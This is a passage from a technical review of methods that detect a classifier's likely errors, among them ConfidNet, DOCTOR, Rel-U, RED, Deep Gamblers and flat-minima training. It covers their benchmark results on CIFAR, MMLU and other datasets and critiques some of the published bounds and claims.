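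- **Finite samples** covers the uncertainty of measuring on n test inputs. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many test inputs halve it.
- **Shift and imperfect training** covers test data that differ from the training data, and training that stops short of the best available fit.

The printed formula for the limited-model term is wrong. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, it averages |η_h − η|, where η is the probability that the true class is 1 and η_h is the probability that the classifier is right. If an input certainly belongs to class 0, a best-possible classifier answers 0, so η_h is 1 and η is 0, and |η_h − η| takes its maximum value of 1 although the prediction is perfect. A classifier that always answers 1 has η_h equal to η everywhere, so its term is zero however often it is wrong.

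The printed bound can therefore fail. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.3 on every input and the classifier always answers 1. Its accuracy is 0.3, so at a coverage of 0.3 a perfect ordering would have an accuracy of 1, and the gap is 0.7. The label-noise term is 0.3 and the limited-model and ranking terms are zero, so the total is only 0.3, which is smaller than the gap.

Replacing the term with max{η, 1 − η} − η_h fixes both problems. The new term is zero when the classifier gives the most probable answer, and otherwise it equals the accuracy lost by giving a less probable one. In the failed example it is 0.4, which raises the total to the required 0.7.

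Even after this repair, the terms do not divide the gap into separate parts. On any input, label noise and the corrected limited-model term add up to e(x), so the average of their sum over the accepted inputs is the whole selective risk. That is at least as large as the gap, and adding the ranking term counts some of the same errors twice. Rabanser and Papernot caution that the terms interact, because a stronger model often improves the ranking too.

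For someone choosing a detector, a simpler split is exact:

gap = (perfect ordering − best detector) + (best detector − actual detector).

Each name stands for the accuracy at the chosen coverage, with the classifier held fixed. Changing the score can shrink only the second bracket, the ranking error. Reducing the first takes a better classifier, cleaner labels or more informative inputs.

### What the experiments found

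Rabanser and Papernot varied label noise and model strength separately on artificial data points that form two interlocking crescents. The gap widened when the crescents overlapped more and when a linear model replaced a small neural network. In relabelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy at a given coverage was lower for the images that human labellers disagreed on most. Those images may also be hard for reasons other than noisy labels, so the artificial data give cleaner evidence.

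The same experiments appear in Rabanser's doctoral thesis. For CIFAR-100, Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports these values of e-AURC:

| Network | MSP | MSP after temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

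Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and gives the network an extra output for abstaining. The ensemble averages five networks that start from different random weights. Temperature scaling hardly changed the gap. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap by 0.053, far more than any change of method on a given network.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better ranking, because self-adaptive training and ensembles change the predictions as well as the scores, and a more accurate classifier tends to have a lower e-AURC anyway. The remaining gap may also be unavoidable. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the best possible detector has an e-AURC of 0.033, the same as the ResNet-18's MSP.

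Experiments on language models allow a check, because Rabanser and Papernot also report accuracy. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects). The confidence score was the MSP for the first token of the answer. A random score has an e-AURC of −a ln a, which gives a standard for each accuracy:

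| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | e-AURC of MSP | e-AURC of a random score | MSP as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

A larger model does reduce the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot argue from these results. But the last column suggests that the larger model got more answers right without getting better at ranking them. Its e-AURC fell about as much as a random score's would have.

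They also divided the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the smaller model, the MSP's e-AURC was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. A random score has an e-AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so the MSP cannot have been much better than random on the quarter with the least agreement. But the split does not isolate label noise, because questions on which people and models agree are also likely to be easy for another language model.

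To test shift, they applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and compression, to CIFAR-10 images. Rabanser gives an e-AURC of 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the most severe level. Lower accuracy probably does not explain the whole increase, and the MSP also seems to rank predictions worse on damaged images. If the classifier was about 95% accurate on clean images, its e-AURC there was 8% of a random score's. At the most severe level it was at least 29%, because a random score's e-AURC cannot exceed 0.368 at any accuracy.

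The most direct test of whether a detector could improve on the MSP used a trained loss predictor. Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and kept the other 20% for the predictor, a small network with two hidden layers. Its inputs were the 512 penultimate features, which the classifier's last layer turns into logits. They trained it to output 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. After each pass through the data, they compared its squared error on test images with that of the classifier's own estimate, 1 − MSP, and recorded how much the predictor's advantage had changed since the first pass.

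The advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for the ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but barely changed for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes, it grew even more for the ordinary classifier, and only the ensemble showed no clear growth.

When labels are noisy, a classifier can fall short of an oracle even if no loss predictor can improve on its own estimate. If the classifier gave exact probabilities for the easy and hard inputs, a loss predictor could gain nothing, but the system would still be 9.4 percentage points below a perfect ordering at a coverage of 0.895. Rabanser and Papernot therefore go too far in concluding that a classifier is "effectively oracle-optimal" when the loss predictor cannot improve on its estimate. A loss predictor's failure suggests at most that the MSP is close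 to the best possible detector, and a stronger predictor might still succeed.

A growing advantage could also come from better calibration rather than better ranking, because squared error rewards both. If the classifier becomes more overconfident during training, the loss predictor's advantage can grow because its probabilities are more realistic, even if both scores rank the inputs in the same order. The advantage still grew on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, which makes overconfidence alone a less likely explanation, but comparing the AUROC of the two scores on the same classifier would be a better test.

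## Can an added head learn to predict the classifier's errors?

An auxiliary head is a small network that takes a classifier's internal activations and outputs a confidence score. The obvious way to train one is to run the classifier on labelled examples and train the head to output 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. With unlimited examples, a flexible enough head would approach 1 − e(x), the best possible score.

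In practice the head has few errors to learn from, because a large network can fit nearly all of its training set. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, report a CIFAR-100 classifier that got 95.56% of its training images right but only 65.96% of held-out ones. If a head is trained on those same training images, only about one example in 23 is an error, compared with about one in three among new images. The training errors may also be atypical, since they are the images the network could not fit even after many passes.

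### Mixing the label into the prediction

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train a confidence branch without an explicit target for confidence. They compare this to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one, so their requests show where they are unsure.

The branch usually takes in the penultimate features and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. It trains together with the classifier. During training, c controls how much of the correct answer is mixed into the softmax output p:

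p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y,

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss for one example is

−ln p′(true class) − λ ln c.

The first term is the usual classification loss, computed on the mixed output. The second penalizes the network for using the hint, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the true class a probability of only 0.1. Without a hint (c = 1), the loss is 2.30. With c = 0.37, the mixed probability rises to 0.67 and the total loss falls to 0.90, including a penalty of 0.50 for the hint. If the classifier gives the true class 0.9, the loss without a hint is 0.11, and any hint would raise it. For a single example, the value of c that minimizes the loss is 1 when the true class has a probability p of at least 1/(1 + λ), and λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p)] when p is lower. Training therefore pushes c down on examples where the true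 class gets a low probability.

There are no hints at test time. The classifier predicts as usual, and c serves as the confidence score (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025).

Without a correction, c often drifted to 1 for every example, so DeVries and Taylor set a budget for the average of −ln c. The budget was usually 0.3, which corresponds to a typical c of about 0.74. After each update, they raised λ if the average was over budget and lowered it if the average was under. They also gave hints on only half of the examples, because the network sometimes relied on the hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries.

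The shortage of errors affects this method too. When the network learned to classify every training image correctly, the branch began to give low confidence to easy images. The budget probably contributes to this, since λ keeps falling until the network takes hints on some images. DeVries and Taylor countered the problem by making the training images harder, with random crops, flips and masked-out patches, so that the classifier kept making mistakes.

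They compared the branch with the MSP on novel inputs. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and mixed the test images with pictures from other collections. On CIFAR-10, the branch raised the AUROC from 94.1 to 95.3, from 92.9 to 95.7 and from 93.9 to 97.1. On SVHN, the gains were 1.6 to 2.0 points. The MSP came from separate classifiers without the branch, but their error rates were within about 0.2 points of those with it, so accuracy explains little of the difference. Their tables don't compare the branch with the MSP on ordinary errors, so these results don't show whether the branch is a better error detector.

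### Predicting the probability of the true class

ConfidNet, the head that Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This target equals the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the classifier is right and is lower when it is wrong. For example, if the softmax gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", the MSP is 0.6, and the target is 0.6 if the animal is a cat but 0.3 if it is a dog.

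Two simple facts make this a good way to separate right from wrong predictions among K classes:

- **Above 1/2, the prediction must be right.** The other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can have a higher probability than the true class.
- **Below 1/K, the prediction must be wrong.** K probabilities that sum to one cannot all be below 1/K, so some other class has a higher probability than the true class.

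Between the two limits, the true-class probabilities of right and wrong predictions can overlap. A right prediction can have a true-class probability of 0.40 if the remaining 0.60 is spread thinly over many classes, and a wrong one can have 0.45 if the classifier gave 0.55 to another class. On CIFAR-10 the overlap was extremely small. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, a longer version of the work, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) again suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident and so seldom give middling probabilities.

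But computing the true-class probability requires the label, which isn't available at test time. ConfidNet has to estimate it from the input, so it gives the same score to two inputs it cannot distinguish, even if the classifier is right about only one of them. The clean separation therefore shows that the target is sensible, but not that a network can learn it.

Training has three steps:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
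2. Attach a head of five fully connected layers to the penultimate layer. Train it on the classifier's training set to minimize the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability.
3. Copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy together with the head, at a low learning rate and with dropout switched off. The classifier keeps its original layers, so its predictions stay the same.

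Both scores are therefore tested on the same errors. The table shows the 2019 results in percent. The last column is for a variant trained on held-out images instead of the training set. CamVid is a dataset of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel.

| Data and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area (errors positive), MSP | Same, ConfidNet | Same, ConfidNet trained on held-out data |
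|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.13 | 97.83 | 37.70 | 57.37 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.63 | 98.82 | 35.05 | 45.89 | 34.22 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 93.20 | 93.44 | 48.18 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.53 | 92.12 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.67 | 86.28 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 84.42 | 85.02 | 48.53 | 50.51 | 50.15 |

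ConfidNet beat the MSP in every test, but it raised AUROC by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. On CIFAR-10, when a correct prediction was paired with a wrong one, the share of pairs in which the wrong one got higher confidence fell from 8.5% to 7.9%. The gains in area under the precision-recall curve were larger, especially on MNIST, where errors are rarest. The results include no margin of error across repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

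To test a remedy for the shortage of errors, Corbière and colleagues trained the head on a held-out 10% of the data. This made the detector worse on five of the six tests, and it fell below the MSP on SVHN and both MNIST classifiers. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both parts of the data, so the smaller held-out part contained fewer errors in total.

CIFAR-100 was the exception, but its result improved by only 0.17 points. The accuracies above imply about 2,000 errors among its 45,000 training images and 1,700 among the 5,000 held-out ones. The head therefore had nearly as many errors to learn from when trained on the held-out images, and those errors resembled the classifier's errors at test time. So a shortage of realistic errors does not seem to be the only thing that limits ConfidNet.

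They also tried the plain target of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use. The precision-recall area was 47.95 on CIFAR-10 and 48.96 on CamVid, between the MSP and ConfidNet in both cases. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on ConfidNet, gives the same explanation as the original paper, that the true-class probability contains more information about each example, which helps when errors are few. That probability distinguishes a near miss, where the true class got 0.45, from a confident error, where it got 0.01, while the plain target is 0 for both.

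### DOCTOR's sum of squares

The graded target also has a drawback. A head that minimizes squared error learns the average of its target over the inputs it cannot tell apart. If the true class probabilities are q₁ to q_K and the softmax probabilities are p₁ to p_K, that average is

Σ qₖ pₖ.

If the softmax is exact, q equals p and the average becomes Σ pₖ², the sum of the squared softmax probabilities, which can rank inputs differently from the MSP. For example, a ten-class classifier with an exact softmax might give two classes a probability of 0.5 each for input A, and for input B give one class 0.68 and split the rest equally among the other nine. The prediction for B is more likely to be right, but its sum of squares is lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.50 for A. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would therefore wrongly rank A above B, while the MSP would rank them correctly. The plain target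 does not have this bias, because its average is exactly the probability that the prediction is right.

DOCTOR, a 2021 method by Granese and colleagues that needs no training, uses the same sum of squares as its score. They derived it differently, as the probability that two labels drawn at random from the softmax output agree. They argue that the MSP throws away information by using only the largest probability.

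That extra information made almost no difference on images. DOCTOR's AUROC was 94.0 against the MSP's 93.8 on CIFAR-10, and 87.0 against 86.9 on CIFAR-100. The two tied at 84.9 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and at 92.3 on SVHN. The reported gains on text were larger. DOCTOR scored 89.7 against 87.4 on reviews of fashion products, 68.8 against 67.3 on software reviews, and 84.4 against 83.7 on IMDb film reviews.

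DOCTOR and the MSP rank the IMDb reviews identically and must have the same AUROC, so the reported gain cannot come from better ranking. With two classes, the sum of squares is m² + (1 − m)², where m is the MSP, and it rises whenever m rises. A second version of DOCTOR in the paper uses the ratio (1 − m)/m, which gives the same ranking as the MSP for any number of classes. Yet its reported AUROC is 68.5 on CIFAR-10 and 89.7 on the fashion reviews, compared with 93.8 and 87.4 for the MSP. These differences must come from how the curves were computed, perhaps from the choice of thresholds, whose effect the paper examines in an appendix. The text results are therefore not evidence that DOCTOR beats the MSP.

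Granese and colleagues got clearer gains by changing the image slightly before scoring it. They move every pixel a tiny step in the direction that makes the prediction look less reliable. This raised DOCTOR's AUROC to 95.2 on CIFAR-10, 88.2 on CIFAR-100, 86.1 on TinyImageNet and 93.0 on SVHN. But the second version of DOCTOR, which is the MSP in another form, reached 94.8, 87.4, 85.3 and 92.8 with the same step and a temperature of 1.5. Using the sum of squares instead of the MSP therefore added 0.2 to 0.8 points. They had no validation set and reported settings that gave good average results on these data, which may inflate all the adjusted scores.

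### Learning which classes get confused

DOCTOR treats all classes alike. If a classifier gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to a second class, DOCTOR's score is the same whether the second class is "dog" or "truck". But classifiers often confuse cats with dogs and rarely confuse cats with trucks, so an operator should probably trust the prediction less when the second class is "dog".

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn these relations from held-out predictions. Their method, Rel-U, gives each pair of classes i and j a weight dᵢⱼ and computes

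uncertainty = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

The weight between a class and itself is zero. If all the other weights are 1, the sum equals 1 − Σ pₖ², which is DOCTOR's score with its direction reversed. If the weight is 1 between cats and dogs but 0 between cats and trucks, the cat-or-dog prediction above has an uncertainty of 0.42 and the cat-or-truck prediction has an uncertainty of 0.

Training looks for weights that make the uncertainty high on wrong predictions and low on right ones. The solution is a formula, so there is no network to train. Up to a common scale, each weight is

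dᵢⱼ = max{0, λ · (average of pᵢpⱼ over wrong predictions) − (1 − λ) · (average of pᵢpⱼ over right predictions)}.

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the wrong predictions count. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes and CIFAR-100 has 4,950, so the method has far more weights to estimate when there are many classes.

Dadalto and colleagues used part of each test set to learn the weights and the rest to measure performance. They mainly report the percentage of wrong predictions that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones, so lower is better. For "tuned" scores, they also used the held-out part to choose the best temperature and the best small change to the image, as well as the best λ for Rel-U.

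| Score | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.7 | 45.1 | 25.8 | 42.9 |
| MSP, tuned (a method called ODIN) | 24.5 | 41.7 | 19.4 | 38.3 |
| DOCTOR | 31.1 | 44.4 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| DOCTOR, tuned | 21.5 | 41.5 | 14.3 | 34.9 |
| Rel-U | 32.7 | 45.7 | 26.2 | 40.6 |
| Rel-U, tuned | 18.3 | 41.5 | 14.1 | 32.7 |
| Small network trained on held-out errors | 37.3 | 78.4 | 33.6 | 63.3 |

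Tuned Rel-U let through 4 to 14 percentage points fewer errors than the MSP. Most of that margin does not come from the learned weights. Without tuning, Rel-U was about level with the MSP and slightly worse than DOCTOR on all four classifiers. Tuned DOCTOR, which learns no class relations, came within 3.2 points of tuned Rel-U on every classifier. Dadalto and colleagues also report similar AUROC for all the methods, so the benefit is concentrated at thresholds that accept nearly all correct predictions.

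Rel-U did help when the softmax was badly calibrated. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, DOCTOR missed 76.0% of the errors and untuned Rel-U missed 51.7%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, closed most of the gap by lowering DOCTOR's figure to 55.4%, while Rel-U's was 53.0%.

The last row of the table gives results for a network trained to tell the classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, takes the classifier's hidden representation as input and was trained on the same held-out data as Rel-U. It did worse than the MSP on all four classifiers. The gap is 20 to 33 points on CIFAR-100, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because both scores vary by around 5 points between random splits.

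A shortage of errors may not fully explain this result either. If half of the CIFAR-100 test images were used to train the detector, it had about 1,300 of the DenseNet's errors to learn from, not far short of the 1,700 in ConfidNet's held-out test, where the head beat the MSP. The two tests used different classifiers, heads and measures, but the graded target may explain part of the difference in results. However, Rel-U generally performed better as Dadalto and colleagues gave it a larger share of the test set, especially on CIFAR-100.

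### Does the head only relearn the softmax?

The penultimate features determine the MSP, so a head that reads them can learn to reproduce it. To do better, the head has to find evidence of errors in the features that the last layer doesn't use or uses poorly. The last layer was trained on the same features to identify the class, so it probably already uses much of the evidence that points to a different answer.

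ConfidNet's target equals the MSP whenever the classifier's prediction is right, so training on it encourages the head to copy the MSP. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.56% of the training images. The head could learn to score lower than the MSP only from the other 4.44%.

Fine-tuning gives some evidence about how much the features limit the head. On CIFAR-100, the MSP had a precision-recall area of 71.99. The head alone raised it to 72.68, and fine-tuning a separate copy of the earlier layers raised it to 73.68, so more than half of the gain came from fine-tuning. On MNIST, by contrast, the head alone raised the small convolutional network's area from 35.05 to 43.94, and fine-tuning added only 1.95 points. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* also reports that a deeper head performed no better, so the size of the head does not seem to be the limit.

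Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 loss predictor, a similar head trained on held-out predictions, gained on the MSP during training on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. This fits both explanations, because a harder data set gives the head more errors to learn from, and the classifier's softmax may also leave more evidence unused. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the classifier fixed, train the head on increasing numbers of held-out errors, and see whether its AUROC levels off at the MSP's.

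A head that starts from nothing can also do worse than the MSP, because it has to rediscover a good ranking from a small number of errors. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, avoid this by keeping the MSP and learning only a correction to it. Their detector, RED, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on its training and validation data. Record 1 for each right prediction and 0 for each wrong one.
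2. Subtract the MSP from this number. A right prediction with an MSP of 0.9 leaves 0.1, and a wrong one leaves −0.9.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to these differences. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases, along with a measure of its own uncertainty. Here, two cases count as similar if their inputs are alike and their softmax outputs are alike.
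4. For a new input, add the predicted difference to the MSP.

Suppose a new input has an MSP of 0.9, and the classifier was right on only 60% of the similar cases that also had an MSP of 0.9. Their average difference is −0.3, so RED moves the score from 0.9 towards 0.6. If no known case is similar, the predicted difference is close to zero and the score stays near the MSP.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection used to compare learning methods. They trained ordinary neural classifiers and repeated each test ten times. Their main measure was average precision with errors as positives, which is close to the area under the precision-recall curve. RED was significantly better than the MSP on 87 data sets and significantly worse on none, with no clear difference on 35. By AUROC, it was better on 61, worse on one and not clearly different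 on 60. In the same tests, ConfidNet ranked below the MSP on average.

They also tested larger image classifiers, giving every detector the logits instead of the raw image as input. The table shows average precision in percent.

| Detector | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.09 | 48.76 | 71.78 |
| RED | 49.88 | 52.51 | 73.40 |
| Introspection-Net | 42.11 | 40.52 | 69.73 |
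| Gaussian process without RED's correction step | 40.71 | 6.43 | 29.24 |

Introspection-Net, an earlier head, learns to predict from the logits whether the classifier is right. The logits contain everything needed to compute the MSP, but the head did worse than the MSP on all three classifiers, and the ordinary Gaussian process did worse still. These results suggest that keeping the MSP as a starting point matters, though it is not enough by itself. Qiu and Miikkulainen also tested a version of RED that predicts the difference from the MSP with a linear model instead of a Gaussian process. The full version of RED was significantly better than the linear one on 77 of the UCI data sets and worse on none.

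They report that RED's advantage was greatest where the training data contained few errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a shortage of errors holds detectors back, because they measured the improvement as a percentage of the MSP's average precision, which tends to be low when errors are rare. An increase from 5% to 8% counts as a 60% improvement, although the detector is still poor. On the image classifiers, the absolute gains were 1.6 to 3.8 points.

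RED still needs examples of the classifier's errors. If the classifier is right on every training and validation example, every difference is positive and the data contain no prediction whose score should fall. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest setting aside data that include at least one error. This makes it possible to train the detector, but a single error may provide little information for predicting others.

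## Does retraining the classifier make its mistakes easier to find?

An auxiliary head leaves the classifier unchanged and has to learn from the few errors it makes. Other methods change how the classifier trains, so that its own output ranks right predictions above wrong ones. They can learn from more than errors, for example from how early the network learned each image or from images outside the data set. But retraining also changes which predictions are wrong, so AURC may improve only because the classifier is more accurate.

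### An extra output for abstaining

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, compare classification to a horse race in which the gambler may keep part of the money. The network has one output per class and an extra one for abstaining, and the softmax divides a stake of 1 among them. A bet on the true class returns o times its value, a bet on any other class loses, and the share on abstaining comes back unchanged. The loss for one example is

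−ln(o · p(true class) + p(abstain)).

Suppose o is 2.2 and the network puts 0.90 on "cat", 0.02 on "dog" and nothing on abstaining. If the image shows a dog, the loss is 3.12, and moving 0.30 from "cat" to abstaining would cut it to 1.07. If the image shows a cat, the same move adds only 0.20 to the loss. Training therefore favours abstaining on images the network often gets wrong.

At test time, an abstention output above a threshold marks a prediction as doubtful, and the operator sets that threshold on validation data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* instead gives a fixed rule that accepts a prediction if its probability times o exceeds the abstention output.

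The payoff o has to be between 1 and the number of classes. Otherwise, the best strategy is either to always abstain or to never abstain. Low payoffs made training unstable. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned only to abstain, so Liu and colleagues trained them with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the training data.

Even a perfectly trained abstention output can rank inputs wrongly. If an input has two classes with a probability of 0.5 each and the payoff is 2.2, betting half the stake on each class returns 1.1 whichever is right, so the best strategy puts nothing on abstaining. If another input has one class with a probability of 0.9 and nine others that share the rest equally, the best strategy puts 0.18 on abstaining. The abstention output would therefore rank the first input as the safer prediction, although that prediction is more likely to be wrong.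 A payoff below 2 prevents this mistake, but the best single models used 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on SVHN. Liu and colleagues argue that the method helps mainly because its loss leads the network to learn better internal features.

They tested VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a two-class dataset of cats and dogs. The table gives the percentage of accepted predictions that were wrong.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers | SVHN, MSP | SVHN, Deep Gamblers | Cats and dogs, MSP | Cats and dogs, Deep Gamblers |
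|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.12 | 3.21 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 2.93 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 3.49 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

On CIFAR-10 and on cats and dogs, the Deep Gamblers classifier made fewer errors than the MSP baseline even at full coverage, so part of its advantage comes from accuracy. SVHN gives a cleaner comparison because the two classifiers were about equally accurate. At 90% coverage on SVHN, Deep Gamblers made about 30 fewer errors on the 23,400 accepted images. The gain is small, and the MSP figures were taken from an earlier paper, not rerun.

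### Confidence that follows the training history

A network may end up classifying every training image correctly, but it learns some much earlier than others. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) use this history as a substitute for errors. They record whether the network classifies an image correctly each time it comes up in training. The share of correct answers so far, c, is a rough guide to how easy the image is.

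Their correctness ranking loss (CRL) compares images in pairs. If image i has a higher c than image j, the loss is

max{0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ)},

where κ is the network's confidence, for example the MSP. Suppose the network got one image right in 90% of passes and another in 60%. The first image's MSP should then be at least 0.30 higher. If the MSPs are 0.95 and 0.85, the loss is 0.20. Pairs with equal histories add nothing. Moon and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary one and compare each image only with the next one in its batch, so training takes hardly any longer.

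The clearest result is for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 94.11% with ordinary training and 94.00% with CRL, but AURC fell from 9.11 to 6.02 and e-AURC from 7.34 to 4.21, so the gain must come from better ranking. (All AURC and e-AURC values from here on are multiplied by a thousand.) The gain was much smaller on the other two CIFAR-10 networks, where e-AURC fell from 5.10 to 4.83 for VGG-16 and from 3.82 to 3.49 for DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, CRL improved both accuracy and ranking, with accuracy rising by 0.6 to 1.4 points and e-AURC falling by 10% to 21%.

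An ensemble of five ordinary networks did better than one network trained with CRL, but took five times the computation. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110, the ensemble had an AURC of 54.91, compared with 73.59 for the CRL network. Training all five networks with CRL lowered the ensemble's AURC by only about 2, to 52.87, whereas CRL lowered a single network's by almost 14.

### Flat minima

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, noticed that a classifier's error ranking can get worse while its accuracy is still improving. When they trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell in the last phases of training while test accuracy kept rising. They propose looking for a flat minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), an earlier version of the work, proposed the same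 remedy.

Their procedure, FMFP, combines two existing techniques:

1. **Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM)** moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.
2. **Stochastic weight averaging (SWA)** averages the weights the network had at several points late in training. On CIFAR, the averaging starts from an ordinary network after 120 of its 200 passes.

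Zhu and colleagues reason that if small weight changes can't overturn a right prediction, its class must lead by a wide margin. That explains high confidence on right predictions, but a wrong class can also lead by a wide margin. They suggest that flat minima make the network rely less on misleading features, so wrong predictions get lower confidence. They also derive a bound on the classifier's expected error, but it does not directly concern the ranking.

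Combining SAM and SWA doesn't always give the best result. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, SAM alone had an AURC of 4.93 and the combination 5.33, both far below the 9.52 of ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the combination was best, with an AURC of 67.08 against 74.09 for SAM and 69.01 for SWA.

### Training images mixed with outside images

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), by the same four researchers, uses unlabelled images of things outside the classifier's classes. It adds a reject class to the network and blends each training image with an outside image. A blend of 70% cat image and 30% outside image has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". The proportions vary at random, and the network also trains on the unmixed images. At test time the network can predict only the original classes, and the MSP over those classes is the confidence score.

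The blends are meant to resemble uncertain inputs, which ordinary training rarely covers because it pushes the classifier towards full confidence in one class for every image. Both the blending and the reject class matter. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, assigning unblended outside images to the reject class left AURC at 9.55, about the same as ordinary training. Blending without a reject class raised it to 12.38 when the outside image's share of the target was spread evenly over the real classes. The full method lowered it to 6.31.

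Zhu and colleagues used 300,000 outside images that the ordinary classifier was not trained on. They still found a notable improvement when they replaced these images with random noise, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain.

### Better ranking or a better classifier?

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so we can use its formula to separate the two causes. If we keep the ordinary classifier's accuracy but use the new method's AUROC, the resulting fall in AUGRC is the part due to ranking, and the rest is due to accuracy. The table applies this to the ResNet-110 results from Zhu and colleagues and from the OpenMix paper.

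| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC | e-AURC | Share of AUGRC gain due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.30 | 90.13 | 9.52 | 7.87 | |
| CIFAR-10 | CRL | 93.63 | 93.59 | 6.60 | 4.53 | all (accuracy fell) |
| CIFAR-10 | FMFP | 94.36 | 94.07 | 5.33 | 3.71 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenMix | 94.89 | 92.09 | 6.31 | 4.98 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73.30 | 84.91 | 89.05 | 49.71 | |
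| CIFAR-100 | CRL | 74.01 | 86.63 | 77.45 | 40.30 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | FMFP | 75.60 | 87.38 | 67.08 | 34.55 | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenMix | 75.77 | 85.83 | 73.84 | 41.79 | 18% |

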